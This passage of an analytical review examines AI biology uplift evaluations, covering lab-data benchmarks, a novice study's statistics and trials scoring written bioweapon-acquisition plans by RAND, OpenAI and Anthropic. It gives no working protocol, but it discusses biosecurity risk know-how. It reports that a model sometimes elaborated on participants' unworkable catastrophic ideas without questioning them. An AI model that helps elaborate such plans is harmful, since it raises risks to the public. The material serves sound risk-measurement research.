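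Published figures, however, are unusually clean evidence. The scientists who chose them had usually repeated the experiment until it worked, and they labelled the images to make their point. In November 2026 OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks with images from papers may miss. The tasks come from experiments by Ligo, a biotechnology company that designs enzymes, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news article on the release. The tasks include images of gels (which separate molecules by size), plates of bacterial colonies, microscope pictures and instrument readings.

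OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra improved on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that models still fall short on some of this work.

This kind of benchmark is closer than a protocol test to what a beginner would probably want from a chatbot. Someone who doesn't know whether an experiment has worked can photograph the result and ask. But the photograph might be blurred or leave out the part that matters, and a benchmark that uses data from a professional laboratory doesn't test how well a model handles such photographs.

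### Choosing the next experiment

In September 2026, Gamow Labs, a company that works on AI and biological experiments, tested how well AI agents decide what to do next after interpreting results. Agents are models that can work through many steps with tools. The company's benchmark, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), is separate from LAB-Bench and LABBench2. It uses 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. For each decision, the agent received the records that existed at the time, but not the laboratory's interpretation or choice. The agent then had to commit to a next step, and a rubric of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria measured how well its answer matched the laboratory's.

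GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, Grok 4.7 met 29.6%, Muse Spark 1.3 met 28.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash met 18.4%. The intervals are wide (34% to 48% for Astra) because there were only 20 tasks and each model attempted each task once. The results therefore separate the top two models from the weakest but don't show which of the two is better. Astra was much faster than Opus, with a median of 5 minutes per task against 35.

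The agents were better at describing evidence than at acting on it. They met 47% of the criteria that required them to identify what something was, but only 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The agents also tended to fail the same criteria. All five failed 182 of the 406, and all five met 31.

When every model fails the same criterion, the criterion itself may be unreasonable. To check, Reilly and colleagues took five central decisions that no agent had got right and added a sentence to each task that pointed to evidence the agent already had, without giving the answer. GPT-6 Astra then made the right decision in all five cases, and its scores on those tasks rose by 5 to 55 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it.

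The test shows that the five decisions could be made correctly from the records. It is weaker evidence that the model already had what it needed, because whoever wrote the hints knew the laboratory's choice and which evidence had settled it, and at least one hint supplied a principle for ranking experiments. Knowing what to pay attention to is a large part of expertise. If a single sentence from an expert can improve a model's advice this much, an experienced user may get considerably more out of the same model than a novice, who wouldn't know which sentence to add.

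A more basic difficulty is that the answer key records what one laboratory decided. Another competent laboratory might have chosen differently, perhaps because it had different equipment or less money. In one task, four of the five agents proposed the experiment that the laboratory ran first, but ranked it second. That ranking could be a mistake or a reasonable difference of opinion, depending on how strong the case for the laboratory's order was.

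OpenAI has tried to avoid this problem with an internal evaluation called Bio-Probe. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of it. Seven academics supplied 21 experimental results that they hadn't yet made public. For each trial, the model receives a hypothesis and the experimental context, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. The experiment's outcome provides the answer, so nobody has to assume that a laboratory chose well. But predicting a result is only part of choosing an experiment, which also depends on cost, time and how much the result would settle.

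### Carrying out a task with tools

The tests described so far all end with a written answer. An agent with access to software can also produce something that can be tested, such as a program or a DNA design, which makes marking more objective. In one part of LABBench2, models plan a complete cloning experiment, and a program simulates the plan to check whether it would give the intended product. Laurent and colleagues found that tools raised scores on these tasks substantially and narrowed the gap between models. But the models did very badly when they had to fetch the necessary sequences themselves.

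The most direct comparison of agents with experts comes from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of computer tasks in molecular biology from SecureBio. The experts were biologists who could program and had a PhD or equivalent experience, and they had up to five hours per task without AI. Excluding refusals, all eight models tested outperformed the median expert on every task. Some of the experts' errors were in programming rather than biology, so the models' advantage partly reflects software skill.

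The team also tested one of these abilities in a laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a 2025 model, wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which used them to join pieces of DNA. A person set up the equipment, told the model where everything was, and passed back any error messages until the program ran. All three attempts produced the correct DNA. The model did better here than in simulation, probably because the error messages forced it to correct its work, whereas in simulation it didn't always check. The result shows that a model's written output can lead to a successful experiment when a machine does the handling, but not what would happen if a beginner did it.

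OpenAI has also begun to look at longer sequences of work. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of a test, run by Sequitur Research, of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms GPT-6.2 Astra can complete alone. A simulation can cover more steps than a real experiment in the same time, but it includes only the kinds of failure that its designers thought of.

### Do real records make a benchmark harder?

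The two benchmarks with tasks from laboratory records, BenchBench-Protocol and LabBench, both have low scores compared with the old ProtocolQA.

| Benchmark | Origin of the tasks | Marking | Model's score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (2024) | Errors planted in protocols | Multiple choice | 81% (o1-preview) | 79% |
| BioLP-bench (2024) | Errors planted in protocols | Finding the faulty step | 36% (o1-preview) | 38% |
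| BenchBench-Protocol (2026) | Scientists' own changes | Weighted rubric, partial credit | 59.2% (Claude Opus 5) | not measured |
| LabBench (2026) | Laboratories' own decisions | Yes-or-no rubric | 40.8% (GPT-6 Astra) | not measured |

Models might do well on questions that experts invent and badly on real work. Experts tend to include only relevant details in the questions they invent, while real records are full of irrelevant ones. Real decisions also depend on which materials were available, which instruments the laboratory had and what it had already tried. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that the changes experts think up may differ from those scientists make in practice, but they didn't test whether this affects scores.

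The table doesn't support the conclusion, though. o1-preview scored lower on the planted errors in BioLP-bench than Claude Opus 5 did on scientists' own changes, and the two models are almost two years apart. Scores fell by 26 to 46 points from LAB-Bench to LABBench2 without any switch to real records, since experts wrote most of LABBench2 too. A change of format and setting can therefore produce a gap as large as the one people might attribute to realism.

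The developers also selected hard tasks. Sivakumar and colleagues warn that their scores may not reflect the routine adjustments that make up most laboratory work. Gamow Labs reworked any task that a model passed trivially. It also offers to produce more such tasks for partners, which gives it a commercial interest in a benchmark that current models fail. If developers remove the tasks that models pass easily, scores will be low wherever the tasks come from.

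Scores could also depend on what a model memorised in training. Its training data may include a published protocol and discussions of its common problems, but can't include a company's private records. If memorisation matters, real records would lower scores because they are new to the model, and expert-written questions about unpublished work could have the same effect. The answer key could also lower scores if it penalises sensible alternatives to what the scientist did, although expert review should have removed the worst cases.

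To separate these explanations, somebody would have to give experts the same protocols that the scientists modified and ask them to invent changes. The same models would then answer questions about both the real and the invented changes, and the same grader would score them with the same style of rubric. Comparing the real records with existing expert-written tasks would be an easier start. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, has 750 such tasks, also with rubrics and written answers. But the two sets cover different topics and may differ in difficulty for that reason alone. Until someone runs a matched comparison, it would be premature to treat the low scores on real records, which come from only two benchmarks, as a measure of how far models are from being useful in practice.

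### Comparing models with people

The results are also hard to interpret because neither benchmark has an expert score. Scientists would presumably score close to 100% on questions about their own decisions, but colleagues from other laboratories might not. The experts who took BioLP-bench missed well over half of the planted mistakes. Without an expert score, 59% on BenchBench-Protocol could be better than most biologists would manage, or much worse.

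Where there are expert scores, the best models are now well ahead on questions of knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) finds that the model far exceeded the median expert on all five of the knowledge benchmarks it used, which cover virology, human pathogens, molecular biology and highly specialised topics. The progress is uneven, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on two of the five. (These figures leave out refusals.)

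None of these benchmarks involved a novice. As in the VCT, the model starts from material that professionals have prepared. In BenchBench-Protocol this is a suitable published protocol, and in LabBench it is the organised records of a working laboratory. A beginner might choose the wrong protocol or keep poor records, and so give the model less useful material.

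## Novices answering biology questions with and without language models

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a study of how much language models help novices answer biology questions. They compared novices who could use the leading models of mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet, using questions from the VCT, LAB-Bench, ABC-Bench and five other sets. Scale Labs, part of the AI data company Scale AI, says it worked on the study with SecureBio and researchers from the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley.

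### Tasks and participants

| Task set | Subject | Questions or tasks | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Virology troubleshooting | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | General research skills | 28 | 1.5 hours |
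| Humanity's Last Exam | Very difficult academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Research problems in several parts | 20 | 6 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Computer tasks in molecular biology | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A design project in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

The often-quoted limit of 13 hours applies only to the last row, where participants had two hours to study and up to 11 hours for the six parts. For most of the questions the limit was an hour and a half.

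Ten people without a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) answered the 206 questions in the first six sets. Several had degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology. Another 47 people, who had STEM backgrounds and could program, attempted ABC-Bench and Long-Form Virology. At checkpoints every 30 minutes, everyone recorded a best guess and their confidence in it on a scale from 1 to 100. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

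Participants with access to language models could use several models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and compare their answers. They sent about a third of their messages to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Two ways of forming the comparison

The ten non-STEM participants alternated between working with and without models from one task to the next. This within-subjects design compares each person's performance under both conditions. Suppose Ann would get 10% of the questions right without a model and 30% with one, while Ben would get 30% and 50%. If only Ann had a model, both would score 30% and the model would seem useless. If both worked with and without one, each would score 20 points higher with it, regardless of their difference in ability. This design is useful with only ten people, because one unusually able participant could otherwise determine the result.

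The drawback is that people may carry what they learn from one condition into the other. *ReLay* (2026), a study of AI-written summaries for lay readers, had everyone read without a chatbot first, in case using one taught them skills that would improve their later reading. But a fixed order makes it hard to separate the chatbot's effect from those of practice and fatigue. Alternating conditions spreads practice and fatigue over both, but a participant who has learned a concept from a model can still use it when answering the next question without the model. That would raise the control scores and make the uplift look smaller than it is.

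The study used a between-subjects design, in which each of the 47 STEM participants stayed in one condition. This suits long projects because participants would remember a 13-hour task if they repeated it, and could use what they had learned from a model when working without one. However, a difference between the groups may reflect who happened to be in them. Large groups make this unlikely, but the study had only 15 participants per task.

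### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

The main result, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, has a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and the rise in accuracy from about 5% to "over 17%" shows that 4.16 must be one too:

odds without a model = 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053

odds with a model = 4.16 × 0.053 = 0.219

accuracy with a model = 0.219 / 1.219 = 18%

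This agrees with "over 17%". It would be wrong to describe the group with a model as "4.16 times more accurate", because that would put its accuracy at about 21%. If the control group's accuracy was exactly 5%, the interval implies an accuracy of about 12% to 27% with a model, or 2.4 to 5.3 times the control group's. The effect is therefore large even at the bottom of the range.

Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the 5% and 17% for variability, whereas assisted novices' raw scores averaged at least 25% on most of the individual benchmarks. The gap probably arises because the adjusted figures estimate the chance that a typical person answers a typical question correctly, which can be well below the average score. For example, if people have a 50% chance on half of the questions and a 1% chance on the rest, they will average about 25%. But a standard statistical model works with the logarithm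 of the odds, and on that scale the midpoint between 50% and 1% is about 9%.

### Results by benchmark

Zhang and colleagues quote these scores in their text:

| Benchmark | Internet only | With models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |
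| LAB-Bench | | 42.2% | | 60.5% (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | | 27.8% | | 21.1% (best) |
| ABC-Bench, easiest task | 16.7% | 77.8% | | |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | | |

Novices with models outscored the control group on seven of the eight benchmarks. The VCT, the Human Pathogen test and the Molecular Biology test use all-or-nothing marking, so 27.7% on the VCT is a much better result than it looks. The novices with models were also ahead at every checkpoint on a more lenient measure, which counts the statements a person would have to add or remove to correct their answer.

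A lack of time doesn't seem to explain the control group's lower scores on the VCT. On most of the benchmarks, people with models improved the longer they worked, while the control group's scores hardly changed. One would expect this on the VCT, because its developers had filtered out questions that a web search could answer.

Models helped a great deal on two of the three ABC-Bench coding tasks, including one about programming a laboratory robot, but everyone in both groups scored zero on the third.

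Long-Form Virology was the exception. The control group scored slightly higher overall, though not significantly. It did better on three of the six parts, the group with models did better on another, and the two were level on the first. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave both groups the key scientific paper for the project, so participants had to understand a source rather than find one. If so, models may have helped in the other tasks partly by leading beginners to the relevant information. The evidence is thin, however, since there was only one such project and few people attempted it.

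### The comparison with experts

Novices using language models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. They led by 5.5 percentage points on the VCT and by 10.3 on the Human Pathogen test. Experts led by 7.2 points on the fourth, the Molecular Biology test.

These gaps are less certain than the tally of three out of four suggests. Even if two assisted novices answered each of the 60 VCT questions, chance alone could shift their score by about eight points in either direction. On the other two tests, which had 40 questions each, it could shift the score by about ten points. The data are good evidence that novices with models came close to the experts' scores, but weaker evidence that they exceeded those scores.

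The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices could take up to 90. This difference matters less than it might, since the control group had the same 90 minutes and got almost nothing right on the VCT. But the experts might have improved with more time, and they had no access to models. The study therefore compares novices with AI to experts without it. This comparison is relevant to whether expertise is still a barrier, but it doesn't show that the novices have become as capable as the experts.

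### Models often did better alone

In the study, the best models scored higher on their own than people did with access to models. On the Molecular Biology test, the best model scored 49.2% in a single reply, while people who could consult several models for an hour and a half scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%.

A little algebra shows how much was lost. Let M be the share of questions a model answers correctly alone. Let k be the share of those on which the person also ends up with the right answer, and r the share of the model's failures that the person gets right. The assisted score is then

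A = kM + r(1 − M)

On the Molecular Biology test, assisted novices scored 25.3% and the best model scored 49.2%. The novices therefore got at most 51% of the questions that the model got right, and fewer if they also got some right that the model got wrong. On LAB-Bench, the same calculation gives at most 70%.

Some of the loss could come from using a weaker model, since participants didn't know which one was best. They also had a research tool that searches the web and writes a report, but they used it in only 37.5% of tasks. One participant thought the models had no internet access and so couldn't help with recent data. These novices seem to have had too little skill at getting a model to do its best, which AI researchers call elicitation, although Scale Labs notes that some had experience evaluating or prompting language models.

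The participants' own notes suggest another reason. Zhang and colleagues had a language model label the notes for particular kinds of behaviour, without telling it who had worked with AI. Most participants with models asked for a direct answer at some point (80.5%), but most also tried to check what they were told (83.1%), and about half were unsure which model to believe (51.9%). (All the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 77, and the study had only 57 people, so it must have counted some of them more than once.)

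Checking a model's answers is generally sensible, but a novice may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. One participant had a model describe a laboratory procedure, then compared the description with the answer options instead of relying on the model to judge them. The novice therefore did the hardest part of the question, judging the options, despite knowing less about the subject than the model.

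All-or-nothing marking makes it risky for a novice to change a model's answer. If the model has selected exactly the right statements, any change loses the point. If the model has made a mistake, a change gains the point only if it corrects every error and introduces no new one. A novice whose edits are right half the time will therefore lower the score.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and suggest that relying on them too little was part of the problem. They also suggest that the models helped mainly by correcting serious errors, but that explanation is doubtful. In their adjusted analysis, access to models raised the frequency of such corrections by 37 percentage points, but in the simple counts the labels for these corrections appear for only 16.9% of participants with models and 10.3% of those without. For feeling overwhelmed,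 the adjusted and simple differences between the groups have opposite signs. The simple counts weren't designed for comparing the groups, but a discrepancy this large makes the adjusted estimates hard to rely on.

Novices using a model seemed to improve on what models did alone most clearly on Humanity's Last Exam, where they scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a conversation is particularly useful for open-ended problems. But with 18 questions, those scores amount to about five correct answers against four. Some participants had also found questions from this benchmark posted in full online, so a few of their answers may have come from there.

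### Is this peculiar to biology?

Similar results are common in other fields. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the findings in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64. Where the AI was stronger than the person, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Where the person was stronger, the combination did better than the person alone by 0.46. A novice answering virology questions with a strong model is in the group where the combination does worse than the AI alone, so the results of Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern.

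More recent work suggests that the loss is difficult but not impossible to avoid. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared people and AI on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The AI was right on 65.3% of them. Groups of people working without AI were right on a further 12.7%, so a perfect method of choosing between the two would have reached 78.0%. None of the methods tested consistently improved results across tasks, and people who saw the AI's help corrected fewer of its errors.

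Telling novices simply to trust the model would lead them to accept its wrong answers too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong, and people adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not. Copying the model is still the best strategy on a benchmark where it beats the novice overall, but would be a poor one for a task where a single wrong answer has serious consequences.

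The novices in the biology study were not good at judging whether their answers were right. Participants with models were more confident than the control group at every checkpoint, and their confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better. But when they reported being 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group.

### Weaknesses of the study

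The sample is small. The same ten people produced the results on six of the eight benchmarks, and collecting many answers from each of them doesn't show how other people would do. One of the ten may not have been a complete beginner, since that participant's notes on a LAB-Bench question mention past work in a wet lab. All participants received an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. This reduced the temptation to cheat, but somebody with a strong personal reason to succeed might have persisted longer or used the models more skilfully.

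Participants necessarily knew whether they had a model. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which describes a small trial of AI agents for reproducing scientific papers, notes that this makes many uplift studies vulnerable to participants' biases. In the biology study, several people in the control condition wrote that a model would have made the question much easier. If they gave up sooner because they believed this, the comparison exaggerates the uplift. Fixed answer keys prevented marking bias on most of the benchmarks, but they couldn't correct for a difference in effort.

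Cheating in the control condition would have had the opposite effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists unsanctioned use of models by control participants among the main threats to trials of this kind. Zhang and colleagues relied largely on participants' honesty, but the control scores were so low that widespread cheating seems unlikely.

The answers leaked online are a problem mainly for Humanity's Last Exam, and the team stopped collecting data on that test early. A few LAB-Bench questions were also online, and the team asked participants not to look at the answers. Both groups had internet access, so leaked answers alone would not favour the people with models.

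Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through the study, and the team made it available to participants to mirror real conditions. The guidelines recommend fixing model versions so that everyone receives the same treatment. Only 11% of participants used the new model, and the team found no significant effect on the results, so the change is a minor concern.

Long-Form Virology has the most defects. The team gave participants the paper, but accidentally left a required part out of their instructions and so had to mark the final section on seven criteria instead of ten. The models working alone had to find the literature themselves and were marked on all ten criteria. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and these refusals counted as zeros. Comparing people with models on this task is therefore close to meaningless. Comparing the two groups of people is fairer, because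 both had the same paper and instructions.

### Low accuracy in absolute terms

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post written with the help of several chatbots, makes a different objection, which would stand even if the study had been flawless. A novice who gets 17% of the questions right still gets 83% wrong, so the large multiplier hides a low level of competence. The post calls the study overambitious, with too few people of too many backgrounds, and complains that only Long-Form Virology was truly dual-use. (It adds that most tasks were unlikely to trigger the models' safeguards, so participants' reports of little difficulty with them are unsurprising.)

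The point about accuracy is correct, and it is a good reason to report both percentages whenever anyone quotes the 4.16. But a low score on these benchmarks does not by itself show incompetence, since expert virologists scored only 22.2% on the VCT. The claim about dual use goes too far. Although the individual VCT questions concern ordinary laboratory problems, the test's developers deliberately chose methods with dual-use potential.

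The blog post also proposes testing each person on the same question twice, first without a model and then with one. This would remove differences in difficulty between questions, but the second attempt would benefit from the extra time as well as from the model. A third group that made both attempts without a model could separate the two effects.

A better score with a model also does not necessarily mean that the novice has learned anything. One participant wrote of finding answers more than learning the principles behind them, a difference that does not affect the score on a written question. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares this study with the laboratory trial that found no significant benefit, and concludes that AI is removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones.

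The models in the study are now more than a year old. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the one participants used most, had scored 37.6% on the full VCT by itself, and by mid-2026 the best models scored above 55%. A novice who just copied the model's answers would therefore do much better today. It is unknown whether novices who second-guess the model have improved as much, because the gap between assisted people and models alone could have narrowed or widened.

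## Trials that score written plans

In a plan-writing trial, participants get a goal and a limited amount of time to write a plan for a long laboratory project. Some can use a language model, while the others usually have only the internet. Experts mark the plans against a rubric because, unlike most of the questions that Zhang and colleagues gave their novices, the plans have no answer key.

Participants normally plan a hypothetical act of misuse, since that is the danger the organisers want to measure. Nobody could responsibly run the same task in a laboratory, so a written plan is the closest substitute. The organisers keep the rubrics confidential because a full marking scheme could itself serve as guidance.

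### The early trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial that RAND ran with two language models, starting in the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a model. Each member had up to 80 hours over seven weeks. RAND aimed to give every team a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models, so the members weren't novices.

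Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and operational feasibility. They scored each plan separately, discussed their disagreements at a two-day meeting, then gave final scores. RAND combined the two kinds of feasibility with a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. An ordinary average would be 2.88, but the geometric mean is 2.37, because it penalises a plan that is reasonable in one respect and very poor in the other.

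Teams with models averaged 3.30 for viability and teams without averaged 3.52, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the start of the "satisfactory" range. The 12 published scores give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of having a model. The trial is therefore evidence against a large benefit from those models, but it does not rule out a modest one.

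Teams with models scored from 1.98 to 5.11, so who was on the team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. RAND ran three extra teams, all with model access. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. The third team was highly experienced with language models and came first, but Mouton and colleagues found that this was mainly because its members read scientific papers diligently. Only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the discussion stage, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

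One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. The trial therefore measured how useful the models were with their safeguards on.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published at about the same time, describes a larger trial. Fifty biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course completed five written tasks each. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific set the tasks and marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. The tasks were unrelated, so that no participant would learn a complete process.

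Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. Completeness scores were higher by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction is needed because running many tests will probably produce a "significant" result by chance. With five measures, five tasks and two groups, for example, there are 50 possible comparisons, and a full correction would lower the P value threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that a difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. The trial is better described as weak evidence of a small benefit than as evidence of no benefit.

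OpenAI's trial also doesn't show that experts gain more from a model than students do. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time dealing with its safeguards. The students were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither trial was conclusive and that both were more useful for designing later research.

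### Anthropic's trials with novices

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, checked whether seven AI developers had run human uplift trials and credited only Anthropic with one. It listed none for OpenAI, which had run a trial in 2024 on a much older model.

In Anthropic's trials, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans. According to Anthropic, the control group averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reported the ratios to the control group's average as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The ratio for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53 under an updated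 version of the rubric.

The improvement with Opus 4 was large, but the ratio of 2.53 is imprecise. Anthropic gives both the 25% and the 63% as "± 13%". If the 13 points are standard deviations, which describe the spread between people, the true ratio could plausibly be between about 1.7 and 3.7. If they are standard errors, which describe the uncertainty in the average, it could be anywhere from below 1 to above 8. Both ranges include 2.8, which Anthropic had set before the trial as the highest ratio that would keep risk acceptable. Anthropic considered 2.53 too close to that limit to be reassuring, and the result contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

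Anthropic had also set an upper threshold, a ratio of 5 or a "raw uplift" of 0.8 (80 percentage points), which it thought would mean significant additional risk. Nobody could have reached it, because the control group scored 25%, and a perfect score would be only four times that and 75 percentage points higher. A ratio threshold works only if the task is hard enough that people without a model score very low.

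Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts these results with RAND's and attributes the change to better models. Models had improved, but other differences between the trials could also have affected the result. RAND's participants were experienced researchers who worked in teams for weeks, using models that could refuse to help. Anthropic's participants were non-experts with two days and a model that didn't refuse. To isolate the effect of better models, someone would have to repeat one of the trials with the same design and a newer model.

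### Trials with PhD-level biologists

Anthropic then recruited people with PhD-level training in biology but no background in weapons or defence, and gave them 16 hours to write a complete protocol for viral reverse genetics. In the trial of Claude Opus 4.5, 10 people had the model and 11 had only the internet. The group with the model scored about 1.97 times as high.

In 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos Preview. The average rubric scores are usually quoted as 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, a ratio of about 1.7. Anthropic presents the scores in a chart, however, and some people have read the control group's score as 0.27, which would raise the ratio to about 2.4. According to Anthropic, 12 people used Mythos Preview and six had only the internet, so the main comparison involves 18 people. The sample size usually given, 33, also counts protocols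 from ten people who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and from five runs in which Mythos Preview worked as an agent, with no human participant.

Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group. The rubric was worth 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
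|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone, as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with the older Opus 4.5. This may be because the newer model was worse at this task, or because the Opus 4.5 group had four days to spend their 16 hours while the others had three. With ten people in each group, the difference could also be chance.

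All five of the agent's protocols scored at least as well as the median protocol from biologists who had the same model. As with novices answering benchmark questions, it isn't clear how much the biologists contributed. The agent also had tools that the biologists didn't, so the two weren't tested under quite the same conditions.

The ratio was higher in the novice trials (2.53) than in the trials with biologists, but this doesn't show that novices benefit more, because the tasks, rubrics and models were different. Biologists with only the internet also seem to have scored higher than novices with only the internet, which limits the possible ratio. If the control group scores 0.37 out of 1, even a perfect score with AI gives a ratio of only 2.7.

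### When one mistake is enough

Scores rose in both sets of Anthropic's trials, but no participant wrote a plan that would have worked. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial made critical errors. With Mythos Preview, the best protocol still had two critical errors, and Anthropic reports that no participant produced a complete protocol.

This follows from the arithmetic of long procedures. If a protocol has 18 places where it can fail completely and contains m critical errors on average, the chance of avoiding an error at any one of them is 1 − m/18. If the errors are independent and equally likely, the chance of avoiding all of them is

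P(no critical error) = (1 − m/18)¹⁸

| Average critical errors | Chance of avoiding each one | Chance of avoiding all 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 63% | 0.03% |
| 4.3 | 76% | 0.7% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 60% |

On these assumptions, reducing the average from 6.6 errors to 4.3 makes a flawless protocol more than 20 times as likely, but the chance is still below 1%. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 errors as notable, and at 1.8 about one protocol in seven would be flawless. Real errors aren't independent, since someone who misunderstands the method will make several related mistakes and someone who understands it may make none. Flawless protocols are therefore probably more common than the formula predicts.

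The relationship between critical errors and the success rate is far from linear. If a model reduces these errors but every plan still fails, a further reduction of the same size could raise the success rate from negligible to substantial, so the model may not be as harmless as the trial suggests. The number of critical errors is therefore more informative than the average score or the fact that every plan failed.

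Trial designers have tried several ways of marking plans to account for the fact that one critical error can ruin a plan. RAND used the geometric mean. In OpenAI's trial, someone who missed an early step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it. Anthropic counts critical failures separately from points. These methods are all better than adding up the points, but they don't capture what happens when someone tries to carry out the plan. A person in a laboratory might notice and correct an error, so a critical error on paper doesn't always ruin the experiment. But Anthropic emphasises that even experts would find a protocol with a perfect score difficult to carry out.

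Anthropic also ran a more open-ended trial, in which ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. The graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. The added length and detail might earn points on some rubrics without bringing the plan any closer to working.

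### Total and added uplift

Most of these trials measure total uplift, the benefit of a model compared with the internet alone. Anthropic states that it measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. A developer can instead measure added uplift, the benefit of a new model compared with models that people can already use. If the groups are otherwise comparable, the ratios multiply:

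total uplift = uplift from existing models × added uplift

Anthropic's novice trials give an example. The ratio was 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7 and 2.53 for Opus 4, so the added uplift of Opus 4 over Sonnet 3.7 was about 2.53 / 1.53 = 1.65. (This assumes that the two control groups were equally good.)

Reflection AI's November 2026 trial was designed to measure added uplift, in this case whether Beam, which the company was about to release as an open-weight model, would help a novice more than Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Twenty people with no STEM background and at most an undergraduate education had five hours to write a laboratory plan. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had, and none had internet access.

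People with Beam averaged 0.4 points and people with Kimi K3 averaged 6.6. But nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would be about 1.1.

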